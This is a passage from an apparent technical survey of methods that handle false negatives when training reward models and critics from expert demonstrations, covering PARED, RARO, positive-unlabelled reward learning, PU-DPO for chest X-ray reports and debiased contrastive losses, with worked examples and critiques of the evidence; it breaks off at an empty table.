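| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0 | – | 50.1 | – |
| Direct preference optimisation | 46.9 | 82.0 | 47.1 | 54.2 |
| Average of the two ratings | 72.4 | 73.8 | 68.4 | 75.9 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 | 51.7 | 61.8 |

PARED scores higher than direct preference optimisation in every column. This fits the idea that hiding the text helps, but PARED also trains on fresh samples and takes five times as many training steps.

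PARED compares less favourably with the average rating. It is 12 points ahead for the fine-tuned Qwen, level for the initial Qwen and 14 to 17 points behind for Gemma. The demonstrations should help most when the right balance between the ratings depends on the audience. For children, GPT-5.1 was instructed to refuse anything even slightly controversial, but refusals score at most 2 out of 10 for helpfulness. Averaging the two ratings penalises these refusals, while PARED can learn from the demonstrations that they are appropriate. For the fine-tuned Qwen, PARED's win rate with children's prompts was 91.5%, against 79.0% for the average.

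PARED rewards ratings that are typical of the demonstrations, so it can penalise samples that get higher ratings. Gemma's results may show this drawback of imitation. Averaging the ratings avoids the problem.

It is also unclear why PARED improved the fine-tuned Qwen. At the start of training, the classifier could hardly tell the model's samples from the demonstrations. The distance between the features of the samples and the demonstrations then grew from 0.0075 to 0.0236 by the paper's measure, so the improvement didn't come from a closer overall match. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favour certain styles or lengths, and the responses did get longer.

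### Which designs remove the false negatives?

Only answer agreement changes the label of a good sample. With it, the reward model can keep learning to tell right answers from wrong ones as long as the model that writes the samples makes mistakes and the expert's answers are more reliable. But the answers must be short enough to compare, which rules out most letters, explanations and advice.

Fine-tuned positives and PARED leave the good samples among the negatives and limit what the classifier can learn from them. Both still depend on the positives being better on average. They provide less signal about quality when fine-tuning stops helping or when the samples' ratings match those of the demonstrations, which is when false negatives are most common. For open-ended text from a strong model, none of these designs removes the need to judge whether a sample is as good as the demonstration.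 A critic could express that judgement by declaring a tie.

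## RARO: letting the critic declare a tie

RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), the method that Cai and colleagues propose, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, the model receives a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. As the critic, it receives the question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and doesn't know which is which. It reasons about them and then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. It sees only the final answers, not the policy's reasoning. Reinforcement learning trains both roles together with these rewards:

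R_critic = 1[critic picks the expert's answer] + τ_crit × 1[tie]

R_policy = 1[critic picks the policy's answer] + τ_pol × 1[tie]

Here 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Cai and colleagues set τ_pol to 0.6 on all three tasks. They set τ_crit to 0.55 on the two mathematical tasks and 0.5 on poetry.

They first used the maximum-likelihood gradient from the first section to derive a critic that judges one answer at a time. They then switched to a critic that judges pairs of answers, to avoid the instability mentioned in that section.

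### When the critic should declare a tie

Suppose the critic assigns a probability c of at least 0.5 to one answer being the expert's. Picking that answer earns c on average and a tie earns 0.55, so the critic should declare a tie when c is below 0.55. For the ideal pairwise reward in the first section, c is σ of the reward gap between the answers, so the critic should declare a tie when the gap is below log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. On poetry, a tie earns 0.5, so declaring one is never better than picking the more likely answer.

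The critic estimates which response the expert wrote, so a tie doesn't necessarily mean that the two are equally good. In the three-type example with the strong generator, when two equally good responses differ in style, the ideal critic assigns 98% probability to one of them being the expert's and picks it. It would declare a tie on only 15.5% of pairs, the ones where both responses are the same type. The tie option therefore helps with good samples that look like the demonstrations, but not with good samples that contain cues to their source. Short mathematical answers contain few such cues, so they are a favourable case for RARO.

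### What a tie does for the policy

RARO trains the policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each question, RARO samples a group of 16 answers and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. GRPO then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers are as good as the expert's and four are wrong. A critic that can recognise wrong answers but has no tie option must guess on the other 12. Each of those 12 gets a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its reward has a variance of 0.25. If six of the guesses favour the policy, the rewards relative to the average are as follows.

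| Answers | Number | Forced guess | Tie allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, critic guesses "expert" | 6 | +0.625 | +0.15 |
| Good, critic guesses "policy" | 6 | −0.375 | +0.15 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.375 | −0.45 |

When the critic is forced to guess, it penalises half the good answers as heavily as the wrong ones. These errors average out over many groups, but they make each update noisier. When the critic can declare a tie, every good answer gets the same small push upwards and every wrong answer gets a push downwards.

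If all 16 answers tie, each gets a reward of 0.6, which is also the average, so the critic's verdicts produce no update. If the critic had to guess, its verdicts would produce random updates that cancel on average. Allowing ties removes this noise, but once the policy reliably matches the expert, it learns nothing more from RARO, even if a clearer or more complete answer is possible.

### Ties that hide wrong answers

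A critic also earns more reward by declaring a tie when it cannot tell which answer is right. Cai and colleagues report that after around 150 training steps, the critic settled at declaring a tie on about 70% of its outputs. They discuss this alongside tests on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, where the policy eventually solved 41.3% of the test problems. The expert's DeepMath answers are correct, so the two answers are equally good only if the policy's is correct too. If the 70% comes from the same run and the training problems are about as hard as the test problems, at least 29 of those 70 percentage points are ties on wrong answers. Some of these ties may come from a buffer of older policy answers, which supplies half of the critic's training pairs.

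When the critic declares a tie, a wrong answer earns the same 0.6 as a right one, so the tie option can also remove useful signal, especially on problems too hard for the critic.

In the extreme case, the critic declares a tie every time. This earns 0.55 per pair, while random guessing earns 0.50, so it is the best strategy for a critic that has learned nothing. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning step, it defaulted to ties and the policy stopped learning. When they removed the buffer of older answers, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, apparently because the policy cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten, and the critic eventually defaulted to ties again.

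### Results on puzzles, mathematics and poems

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks:

- In Countdown, the model must combine four given integers to make 24. GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations, and the dataset leaves out puzzles that it could not solve.
- In DeepMath, the demonstrations are the final answers to about 103,000 problems, without the worked solutions.
- In the poetry task, the demonstrations are about 40,000 published poems. GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each one and later judged whether the model's poem or the published one was better.

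The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and win rate against the published poem for the third, all in per cent. The "answer-probability reward" trains the model by scoring its reasoning on how probable it makes the expert's answer, so it needs no negatives. The last column shows results for reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers.

| Task | Model size | Initial model | Supervised fine-tuning | Answer-probability reward | RARO | Verifier |
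|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 2.2 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 1.5B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 7.8 | – |
| Poetry | 3B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 17.2 | – |
| Poetry | 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 25.0 | – |

On Countdown, RARO achieves 94% of the improvement from training with a verifier, but on DeepMath it achieves only 55% to 60%. The difference makes sense because checking a Countdown expression takes only a little arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem.

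The comparison with supervised fine-tuning somewhat overstates the critic's benefit. The fine-tuned model learns to answer immediately, while RARO's policy can use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. When Cai and colleagues limited the reasoning to 256 tokens, RARO scored 33.1% on Countdown, below supervised fine-tuning. Much of RARO's advantage therefore comes from learning to search for an answer, although the policy learned this from the critic's reward.

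Choosing among the policy's own answers tests the critic better, because the answers all come from the same source. Cai and colleagues ran a knockout tournament among 16 answers, with the critic as judge. This raised accuracy from 54.4% to 75.0% on Countdown and from 57.8% to 68.4% on DeepMath with the 7B model. The reward models that Sun and van der Schaar trained on demonstrations and samples made selection worse, so RARO's critic has learned more about quality than they did, at least on tasks with short answers. On poetry, the tournament left the 7B model's win rate at 25.0% and raised the 1.5B model's only from 7.8% to 8.2%. Either the critic had learned little about which of the policy's poems GPT-5 would prefer, or the 16 poems were too similar for the choice to matter.

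### How much the tie option contributes

Cai and colleagues tested the parts of RARO separately with the 1.5B model on DeepMath. The full method scored 41.3%, the version without ties 38.6% and the version without pairwise comparison 36.9%, each ±1.9 points.

The ±1.9 is one standard error. It reflects only the limited number of test questions and leaves out any variation from training each version again with a different random seed. If the scores are treated as independent, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 1.9 × √2, or 2.7 points. The tie option's effect of 2.7 points, or about 17 of the 635 test questions, is therefore one standard error, and the 4.4-point effect of pairwise comparison is about 1.6 standard errors. The comparisons could be more precise than this because all versions answered the same questions.

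Cai and colleagues call the tie option crucial for performance, but this evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. There is a good theoretical reason to expect ties to reduce noise, and the result is in that direction, but a difference of this size could easily be chance. Their plot of the policy's reward during training shows that it varied much more without pairwise comparison, but they include no curve for the version without ties, so we don't know whether ties reduced the noise.

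The poetry results weakly suggest that they do. Poetry is the only task where a tie never brings a higher reward than a guess, and the only one where the rewards of the policy and critic swung up and down during training. But poems are also longer and more subjective than mathematical answers, and Cai and colleagues think this may explain the swings.

### Iterative DPO: always preferring the expert

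One baseline applies the usual labelling rule without a critic. It starts from the fine-tuned model and runs three rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO). In each round, the model writes one answer per question, and the expert's answer is labelled as better than the model's. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Model size | Initial model | Supervised fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
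|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| DeepMath | 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 33.2 | 34.2 | 31.9 |
| DeepMath | 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 32.8 |

Every round in every row scored below supervised fine-tuning. With the 7B model on DeepMath, the best round reached 36.9%, compared with 42.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 44.2% for the initial model.

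False negatives are a plausible cause. If the fine-tuned 7B model solves the training problems about as often as the test problems, around 42% of its first samples are correct but still count as negatives. But on DeepMath the demonstration is only a final answer, so most correct samples are probably identical to it. Pairing a sample with an identical demonstration has no effect, as in self-play fine-tuning, so the only false negatives that can affect training are correct answers written in another form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2.

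The explanation fits Countdown better, because many puzzles have several solutions. For the numbers 5, 33, 40 and 26, both (33 + 5) − (40 − 26) and 33 + 5 + 26 − 40 make 24, and DPO would penalise whichever one the expert didn't write.

DPO can also lower the probability of both answers in a pair, as self-play fine-tuning did in the experiments with SPACE. That would hurt accuracy even if every negative label were right. Cai and colleagues don't separate these causes. Both tasks have a verifier, so they could do so by dropping the correct samples from the negatives and repeating the three rounds.

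### A reward without ties or pairs

A follow-up, *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a more capable critic doesn't need ties or pairs. Its critic is a separate language model trained to look at one answer at a time and estimate the probability D that the answer is a demonstration. The policy's reward is D.

Bou and colleagues' method removes the same noise that allowing a tie does. In RARO's single-answer version, the policy receives 1 or 0 depending on the critic's verdict, so an answer that the critic finds 50% likely to be the expert's gets a random reward. With Bou and colleagues' method, that answer always gets 0.5.

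The reward can also remain informative when the judge barely beats chance at telling the sources apart. Suppose each question has one correct answer, the demonstrations are always right and the policy is right 95% of the time. The optimal D is 1/(1 + 0.95) = 0.51 for the right answer and 0 for any wrong one. Because nearly all the samples match the demonstrations, this judge identifies the source correctly only 52.5% of the time, yet its reward separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Bou and colleagues observed something similar in four-digit multiplication. The judge's accuracy fell towards 50% as the policy improved, but its scores remained lower for answers with larger errors.

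The table gives the percentage of test problems solved on the three tasks that have a verifier. In Countdown-Code, the model writes a Countdown expression inside a small program. In the third task, it works out a molecule's formula from a text description of the molecule's structure. The judge's size is in brackets.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Verifier | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
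| Multiplication | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 (0.6B) | 94.9 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 (1.7B) | 87.8 (32B) |
| Molecular formulas | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 (8B) | 81.6 (32B) |

With the larger judges, the learned reward matches or beats the verifier, although supervised fine-tuning is best on molecular formulas. The comparison somewhat favours the learned reward, because Bou and colleagues trained with it for longer and report each method's best score on the test problems. They also didn't compare their reward with RARO's under the same conditions, so the better results could come from larger judges, longer training or different models rather than the form of the reward.

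On Countdown-Code, the judge was still better than chance at identifying the policy's answers. Bou and colleagues suggest this is partly because many puzzles have several solutions, and the policy's differ from the reference solutions. If so, the judge was still scoring correct answers lower because of their form. The policy reached the verifier's level anyway, presumably because wrong answers scored even lower.

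### When the policy's answer is better

In their plain-language summary for ICML 2026, Cai and colleagues describe RARO's critic as judging which answer is better. Their mathematics prompt likewise instructs the critic to determine which answer is correct. But the critic is rewarded for picking the expert's answer, so if the policy's answer is better, the critic earns a reward of 1 for picking the worse one.

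The tie option protects the policy only when its accuracy is close to the expert's. Suppose the expert is right on 90% of questions and the policy makes its mistakes independently of the expert's. Consider the pairs in which exactly one answer is right. While the policy's accuracy is below 88.0%, the right answer is usually the expert's, and the critic gets the most reward by picking it. Between 88.0% and 91.7%, the critic gets the most reward by declaring a tie. Above 91.7%, it gets the most by picking the wrong answer. At 95%, for example, the wrong answer is the expert's in 68% of these pairs. A critic that picks the wrong answer gives the policy a reward of 1 when only the expert is right and 0 when only the policy is right.

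In practice, the critic might not learn to do this. It starts out as a model that tries to follow its instructions, and picking answers it believes to be wrong would go against them. RARO's mathematical tasks cannot show whether it learns to, because their demonstrations are correct and the policy can at best equal them. In poetry, the policy can surpass the demonstrations, and GPT-5 preferred the trained 7B model's poem to the published one in 25% of the test comparisons. If GPT-5 was right and the training prompts were similar, then by the end of training the critic was being rewarded for picking the worse poem in about a quarter of its pairs with fresh samples.

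## Positive-unlabelled reward learning: treating samples as a mixture

RARO's tie option deals with false negatives one pair at a time. Positive-unlabelled learning corrects for them across the whole set of samples, without deciding which individual samples are good. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applies it to adversarial imitation learning. Xu and Denil argue that the purpose of imitation is usually to complete a task, so the discriminator should separate successes from failures rather than the expert from the agent. The demonstrations are then known successes, and the agent's samples are unlabelled because some succeed and some fail.

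### Subtracting the good samples

Let p_good and p_bad be the distributions of the good and bad samples. All the samples together form a mixture:

p_sample(y) = α p_good(y) + (1 − α) p_bad(y).

Rearranging gives the distribution of the bad samples alone:

p_bad(y) = [p_sample(y) − α p_good(y)] / (1 − α).

Nobody has labelled the good samples, so p_good is unknown. The method assumes that good samples have the same distribution as the demonstrations and uses p_demo in place of p_good.

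Now let D(y) be the estimated probability that y is good. With correct labels, the classifier would minimise

α E_good[−log D(y)] + (1 − α) E_bad[−log(1 − D(y))].

The first term penalises low outputs on good responses, and the second penalises high outputs on bad ones. Substituting for p_bad and p_good gives the corrected risk:

α E_demo[−log D(y)] + {E_sample[−log(1 − D(y))] − α E_demo[−log(1 − D(y))]}.

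The first part inside the braces penalises a high output on any sample, as ordinary training does. The second part uses the demonstrations to estimate how much of that penalty comes from good samples, and subtracts that amount.

Suppose α is 0.6 and a classifier outputs 0.9 for every good response and 0.1 for every bad one. The average penalty over all samples is 0.6 × 2.303 + 0.4 × 0.105 = 1.424. The subtracted part is 0.6 × 2.303 = 1.382. The difference, 0.042, is the bad samples' contribution to that average, and we can calculate it without knowing which samples are bad.

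With a finite set of demonstrations, a flexible classifier can exploit the subtraction. If it memorises the demonstrations and gives them outputs very close to 1, the subtracted part grows without limit and the braces become negative. A true penalty on bad samples can never be negative, so Xu and Denil use a non-negative version of the risk, which researchers had already developed for ordinary classification:

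α E_demo[−log D(y)] + max(−β, E_sample[−log(1 − D(y))] − α E_demo[−log(1 − D(y))]).

The slack β allows for small negative values that arise by chance in a training batch. With β = 0, the estimated penalty on bad samples cannot fall below zero, so the classifier gains nothing by separating the two sources further.

### What the correction can change

Minimising the corrected risk at each response gives

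D(y) = α p_demo(y) / p_sample(y),

provided that this is at most 1. It is the probability that a sample y is good, if the assumption holds. It is also an increasing function of the density ratio in the first section, so with unlimited data the corrected discriminator ranks responses in the same order as the ordinary one. The correction can change the size of the reward gaps and reduce memorisation, but it cannot repair a ranking that the density ratio gets wrong.

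Setting α too low has a different effect from setting it too high. Suppose the true value is 0.6, all demonstrations are good and good samples are distributed like them. If the developer sets α to 0.3, the best output for a good response falls from 1 to 0.5, so the discriminator scores every good sample as uncertain. If the developer sets α to 0.8, the loss subtracts more than the good samples contribute. A classifier that outputs 0.99 for good responses and 0.90 for bad ones already brings the term in braces to zero, and nothing in the loss pushes the output for bad responses lower.

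The assumption about p_good matters even more, and it fails for the strong generator in the three-type example because most of that generator's good samples are in the model's style. The table shows the results of the formula for p_bad with the correct α of 0.60.

| Type of response | Demonstrations | Samples | True share of bad samples | Inferred share of bad samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, expert style | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 | −1.03 |
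| Good, model style | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Bad, model style | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.93 |

A negative share is impossible, and the formula also counts good responses in the model's style as the most typical failures. The resulting outputs are 0.12 for good responses in that style and 0.075 for bad ones. The reward gap between them is 0.52, barely more than the 0.47 from ordinary training.

The clamp doesn't help here either. A discriminator that outputs 0.9999 for the expert's style and 0.99 for both types of sample in the model's style has almost no loss, so training could produce one that rates every sample as good. The largest α that avoids negative shares is 0.10/0.85, or about 0.12, but at that value only the samples in the expert's style count as good.

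### Walking, lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil tested the method on three simulated tasks, in which a two-legged figure walks, a robot arm lifts a banana-shaped object, and a robot arm stacks a red cube on a blue one. An expert policy trained on the true reward supplied 50 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking. The discriminator received only camera images, while the policy received numerical measurements of the scene.

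The main baseline was GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which treats all the agent's experience as negative. Xu and Denil strengthened it by randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the images, and also ran it without these changes. They report average learning curves over five runs:

- On walking, every method came close to the expert.
- On lifting, GAIL without the image changes failed from the start. The non-negative method learned faster than the strengthened GAIL and came close to the expert.
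- On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after ten million steps. The non-negative method did much better, although it didn't reach the best possible performance.

The discriminators' behaviour on the lifting task supports memorisation as the explanation. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer held-out ones. The non-negative discriminator accepted all the demonstrations in both sets. It also classed more of the agent's experience as successful as the agent improved, ending near the chosen α of 0.5. Xu and Denil regard this as correct, but ending near 0.5 is weak evidence that 0.5 was the true share, because the average output over the samples equals α at the minimum of the corrected risk, whatever value the developer chose.

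They chose α by search and kept it fixed during each run, although they acknowledge that it should rise as the policy improves. The values were 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. If α only measured the share of successes, we would expect it to be lowest on stacking, the hardest task. It was highest there, so α seems to have partly controlled how strongly the discriminator was restrained. On lifting, the discriminator classed everything as failure when α was too low and as success when it was too high, as the theory predicts. Searching for the α that gave the best policy also presumably relied on the true task reward, which a developer who needs this method doesn't have.

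In another test on lifting, Xu and Denil gave irrelevant objects a different shape in the demonstrations, so the discriminator could identify the source without using the agent's behaviour. The non-negative method still beat GAIL, which is encouraging for dealing with source cues. The mixture formula cannot explain this result, because the cue leaves almost no overlap between the demonstrations and the samples. The clamp is a more likely explanation, because the loss stops pushing the agent's scores down once the discriminator separates the sources well enough to reach the clamp. Xu and Denil acknowledge that which samples then receive high scores depends on what the network generalises from.

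The clamp also seemed to matter in the study's second application, where the positives were states with known rewards and the discriminator's task was to detect where a separately trained reward model was unreliable. On the lifting task, positive-unlabelled training without the clamp did about as well as the baselines, while adding the clamp produced a policy that did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

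### When the demonstrations are the mixture

All this assumes that the demonstrations are good. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, consider sets in which only an unknown fraction is. Their method, UID, reverses the roles: the demonstrations are the unlabelled mixture, and the agent's samples are the known class. Let κ be the share of demonstrations that resemble the agent's current behaviour. UID subtracts that share from the positives, and its discriminator minimises

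max(0, E_demo[−log D(y)] − κ E_sample[−log D(y)]) + κ E_sample[−log(1 − D(y))].

At first, a poor agent's attempts resemble the poor demonstrations, so the subtraction leaves mostly good demonstrations as positives. Suppose half the demonstrations are good, 10% of the agent's attempts are good and κ is 0.5. The optimal output, 1 − κ p_sample/p_demo, is 0.9 for good behaviour and 0.1 for poor behaviour. Ordinary training would give 0.83 and 0.36, so UID separates them more clearly.

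But UID still treats every sample as a negative. If 90% of the agent's attempts become good, UID's outputs become 0.1 for good behaviour and 0.9 for poor behaviour. Ordinary training also reverses the ranking, but by less. UID therefore reduces the harm from bad positives while the agent is weak, but it doesn't solve false negatives when the agent is better than its demonstrations. Wang and colleagues prove that at the optimum the agent matches the whole set of demonstrations, including the poor ones. They describe this as learning from the good demonstrations first and gradually covering the rest.

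The first tests of UID used three simulated walking and running tasks. An optimal policy and three worse ones supplied equal numbers of demonstrations, so a quarter were optimal. The worse policies were either unfinished versions of the optimal one or the optimal one with noise added to its actions. With five runs per method, UID's improvement over GAIL was statistically significant at the 5% level in four of the six combinations of task and mixture type. UID also did best of five methods on a robot task, fitting nuts onto pegs, where only three of the ten human demonstrations were good. It worked with a range of values for κ, and 0.7 was usually the best.

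Wang and colleagues also criticise PU-GAIL, an earlier method that, like Xu and Denil's, treats demonstrations as positive and samples as unlabelled. They accept that it may stabilise training, but argue that it cannot exceed GAIL's limit because it still imitates all demonstrations equally. In their experiments it performed about as well as GAIL or worse. Their objection is fair when demonstrations are poor, but it doesn't contradict Xu and Denil's gains on lifting and stacking, where the demonstrations were good and the discriminator could memorise images. On walking, Xu and Denil also found no clear advantage.

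### Choosing safe negatives in two steps

Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, use the corrected loss to find samples that are probably bad. The agent in their setting cannot practise. It learns from a few expert trajectories, which record only states, and a large pool of other trajectories, some of which may be useful. Their method, TAILO, trains two discriminators:

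1. The first learns from the expert's states and the whole pool with the non-negative loss. TAILO averages its log-odds over each trajectory and keeps the lowest-scoring 80% of trajectories as safe negatives.
2. The second learns from the expert's states and these safe negatives, usually with the ordinary classification loss. If the expert and the pool involve different robot bodies, it uses the non-negative loss again.

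The agent then copies the actions in the pool, giving more weight to those that lead towards high-scoring states. Yan and colleagues don't select safe positives the same way, because a trajectory with one useful segment can have a mediocre average, whereas one that is irrelevant throughout should score low throughout.

This resembles AGILE's filter in the grid world and shares its risk of discarding the most informative negatives. But TAILO's first discriminator allows for good samples in the pool, so it should be less likely to learn a reversed ranking before the filtering begins.

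In the first experiment, the pool contained 200,000 expert steps and one million random steps, so about 17% of it was expert behaviour. Yan and colleagues set α to 0.2, close to that share, though they report that the results weren't sensitive to α. When they removed steps from the trajectories at regular intervals, TAILO remained largely stable and outperformed the alternatives, some of which collapsed. They attribute those collapses to a separate value-estimation step that TAILO doesn't have, so the comparison doesn't show how much the safe negatives contributed. Telling expert movement from random movement is also much easier than finding a subtle error in a text.

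### Findings that a radiologist left out

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh et al., 2026) applies the corrected risk to a language model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The model learns from reports by clinicians, who often omit minor findings. To estimate how often, Kobayashi and colleagues compared older reports with new readings by two radiologists. The reports omitted 11% of cases of fluid around the lungs, 38% of cases of partial lung collapse and 44% of enlarged hearts. These rates may be somewhat high, because a finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it probable.

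The method, PU-DPO, treats each finding separately. An image is positive if its report mentions the finding and unlabelled if it doesn't. A separate language model edits the model's own report into two versions, one with the finding and one without it. Let z be the reward of the version with the finding minus the reward of the other. The loss is

α E_pos[−log σ(z)] + max(0, E_all[−log σ(−z)] − α E_pos[−log σ(−z)]),

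where "pos" means the images whose reports mention the finding, "all" means every image, and α is the share of all images that show it. Both versions come from the same model and editor, so authorship reveals little about the label. A false negative here is an image that shows the finding although its report is silent, which leads ordinary training to prefer the incomplete version.

Kobayashi and colleagues work through a batch of 64 images. Half have reports that mention the finding, and a fifth of the rest also show it, so 60% of the images show the finding (α = 0.6). The model gives the report version that mentions the finding a probability of 0.9 when the finding is present and 0.2 when it is absent. With correct labels, the total gradient weight on images that show the finding would be −0.06, where a negative weight makes the model mention it more. PU-DPO gives the same total, with −0.15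 from the labelled positives and +0.09 from the positives whose reports don't mention the finding. Their formula for ordinary DPO gives −0.10 and +0.18 for these two groups, a total of +0.08, so training would teach the model to omit findings that are present.

Under PU-DPO, the positives hidden among the unlabelled samples still push training in the wrong direction. A stronger push from the labelled positives offsets this, but only if the two groups are similar.

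To set α, Kobayashi and colleagues train a classifier to separate the positive images from the unlabelled ones. For each threshold, they divide the share of unlabelled images that score above it by the share of positive images that do. They take the smallest ratio as their estimate of the share of unlabelled images that are positive, because at a high enough threshold only images with the finding should remain. They then add the known positives to get α for each batch. Alternatively, they estimate the share from a test set labelled by radiologists.

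In the three-type example, the first procedure would estimate the share of good samples as 0.12 instead of the true 0.60, because the highest-scoring responses are those in the expert's style. It estimates the share of samples that look like the demonstrations, which may differ from the share that are good.

In a controlled test, Kobayashi and colleagues deleted 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive mentions at random and gave PU-DPO the correct α. PU-DPO still detected 76% to 77% of the findings at the highest deletion rate, while ordinary DPO detected fewer with each increase. Dr-DPO, which gives less weight to high-loss pairs, also detected far fewer at the higher rates. Dr-DPO had no estimate of how many labels were wrong, and a high loss identifies wrong labels only if the model already separates the cases well.

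On real reports, PU-DPO also detected more findings than ordinary DPO, although some models raised more false alarms. On 500 images labelled by several radiologists, it recovered more of the omitted findings overall, but Kobayashi and colleagues caution that the set is too small for firm conclusions. They also trained each model with only one random seed.

The correction failed for enlarged hearts, where PU-DPO recovered no more omitted cases than ordinary DPO. A statistical test showed that the reported and omitted cases looked systematically different, perhaps because clinicians tend to omit mild ones. As in the three-type example, the known positives don't represent the hidden ones.

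### One teacher answer and many student samples

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, start from the same view of samples but don't use the corrected risk. They want to train a small student model on an organisation's own computers, using only one answer per prompt from a stronger teacher. They treat the teacher's answer as positive and several of the student's answers as unlabelled.

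The student scores each of its own answers, using the teacher's answer as a reference. It also scores the teacher's answer, and the difference between the two scores is the margin m. Each of the student's answers receives a weight proportional to σ(γm) exp(m/τ), where γ and τ are constants. Training moves the student's relative probabilities for its answers towards these weights. A correct answer worded differently from the teacher's can therefore receive a high weight, and the method doesn't need a value for α.

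Kou and colleagues compare this method with two versions of DPO that also use one teacher answer per prompt. One follows the usual labelling rule and always labels the teacher's answer as better than the student's. The other builds its pairs only from the student's answers, ranked by the student's own scores. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o, counting ties as half.

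| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO, teacher always preferred | DPO, student's answers ranked | Weighted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing under constraints | 53.8 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| Expressive writing | 56.8 | 53.3 | 64.3 | 68.3 |
| Counting problems | 53.3 | 46.2 | 53.8 | 57.8 |
| Geometry problems | 61.3 | 45.7 | 63.3 | 72.4 |

The usual rule made the model worse on all four tasks, although Kou and colleagues write that every preference-based method brought clear gains. Ranking the student's answers instead scored 8 to 18 points higher. False negatives could explain part of this difference, but the ranked version also removes the source cue and compares more answers per prompt. The results have no error bars, and the usual rule raised the win rate in a few other combinations of model and task.

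The method requires a competent judge instead of a known α. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that a weak student may score its answers badly, especially when the task needs fine judgement. A reference answer is more useful for scoring a mathematics problem, where the student can compare results, than for scoring a story, where a good answer may have nothing in common with the teacher's.

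## Debiased contrastive losses: correcting for good samples among many negatives

A developer can generate many samples for each prompt, and some losses compare a demonstration with all of them at once. With a demonstration y and K samples y′₁ to y′_K for the same prompt, the usual form is

L = −log [exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + Σ exp(r(y′ᵢ)))].

The fraction is the probability of picking the demonstration when each response is picked with probability proportional to exp(r). Minimizing the loss makes the sum over the samples, which we call the negative term, small relative to exp(r(y)). With K = 1, this is the pairwise loss from the first section. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the general loss using the reward implicit in a policy's probabilities and notes that one negative gives the ordinary DPO loss.

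Good samples among the negatives make the negative term too large. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson et al., 2020) uses the mixture identity from the previous section to estimate the good samples' contribution and subtract it.

### The correction and its origin

Chuang and colleagues study representation learning, in which a network learns to turn images or sentences into useful vectors. A positive pair is typically two altered versions of the same image. The negatives are other images picked at random, so the negatives for a photograph of a dog sometimes include other dogs.

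Translated to rewards, their correction replaces the negative term with K × g, where

g = max{ [(1/K) Σ exp(r(y′ᵢ)) − α (1/M) Σ exp(r(vⱼ))] / (1 − α), e^(−1/t) }.

The vectors v₁ to v_M are demonstrations for the same prompt. If there is only one, M = 1 and v₁ is y. The first part of the braces estimates the average of exp(r) over the bad samples. The second part is a floor that keeps the estimate from becoming too small or negative. The constant t is a temperature that scales the similarities between vectors.

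On STL10, an image dataset, the correction raised classification accuracy by 4.26 points over SimCLR, a standard method. Results were weaker for sentences, where accuracy rose on four of six tasks, by at most 1.6 points, and fell slightly on some others.

In *Contrastive Learning with Negative Sampling Correction*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2024) later tested the correction with three training methods on three image datasets. It improved accuracy by 0.9 to 2.7 points in eight of the nine combinations. But they object that the negatives in representation learning are not drawn at random from the whole mixture, because the known positives have been removed.

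That objection doesn't apply to samples that come straight from a generator, but it would if the developer first moved some good samples to the positives, as answer agreement does. If 60% of the samples are good (α = 0.6) and half of those move, only 43% of the remaining samples are good, so subtracting 60% would overcorrect.

### An example with four samples

Suppose the demonstration has a reward of 1.0 and the four samples have rewards of 1.0, 0.9, −1 and −1. The first two samples are good, so the true α is 0.5. The table shows the negative term and the loss before any floor applies.

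| Calculation | Negative term | Loss |
|---|---|---|
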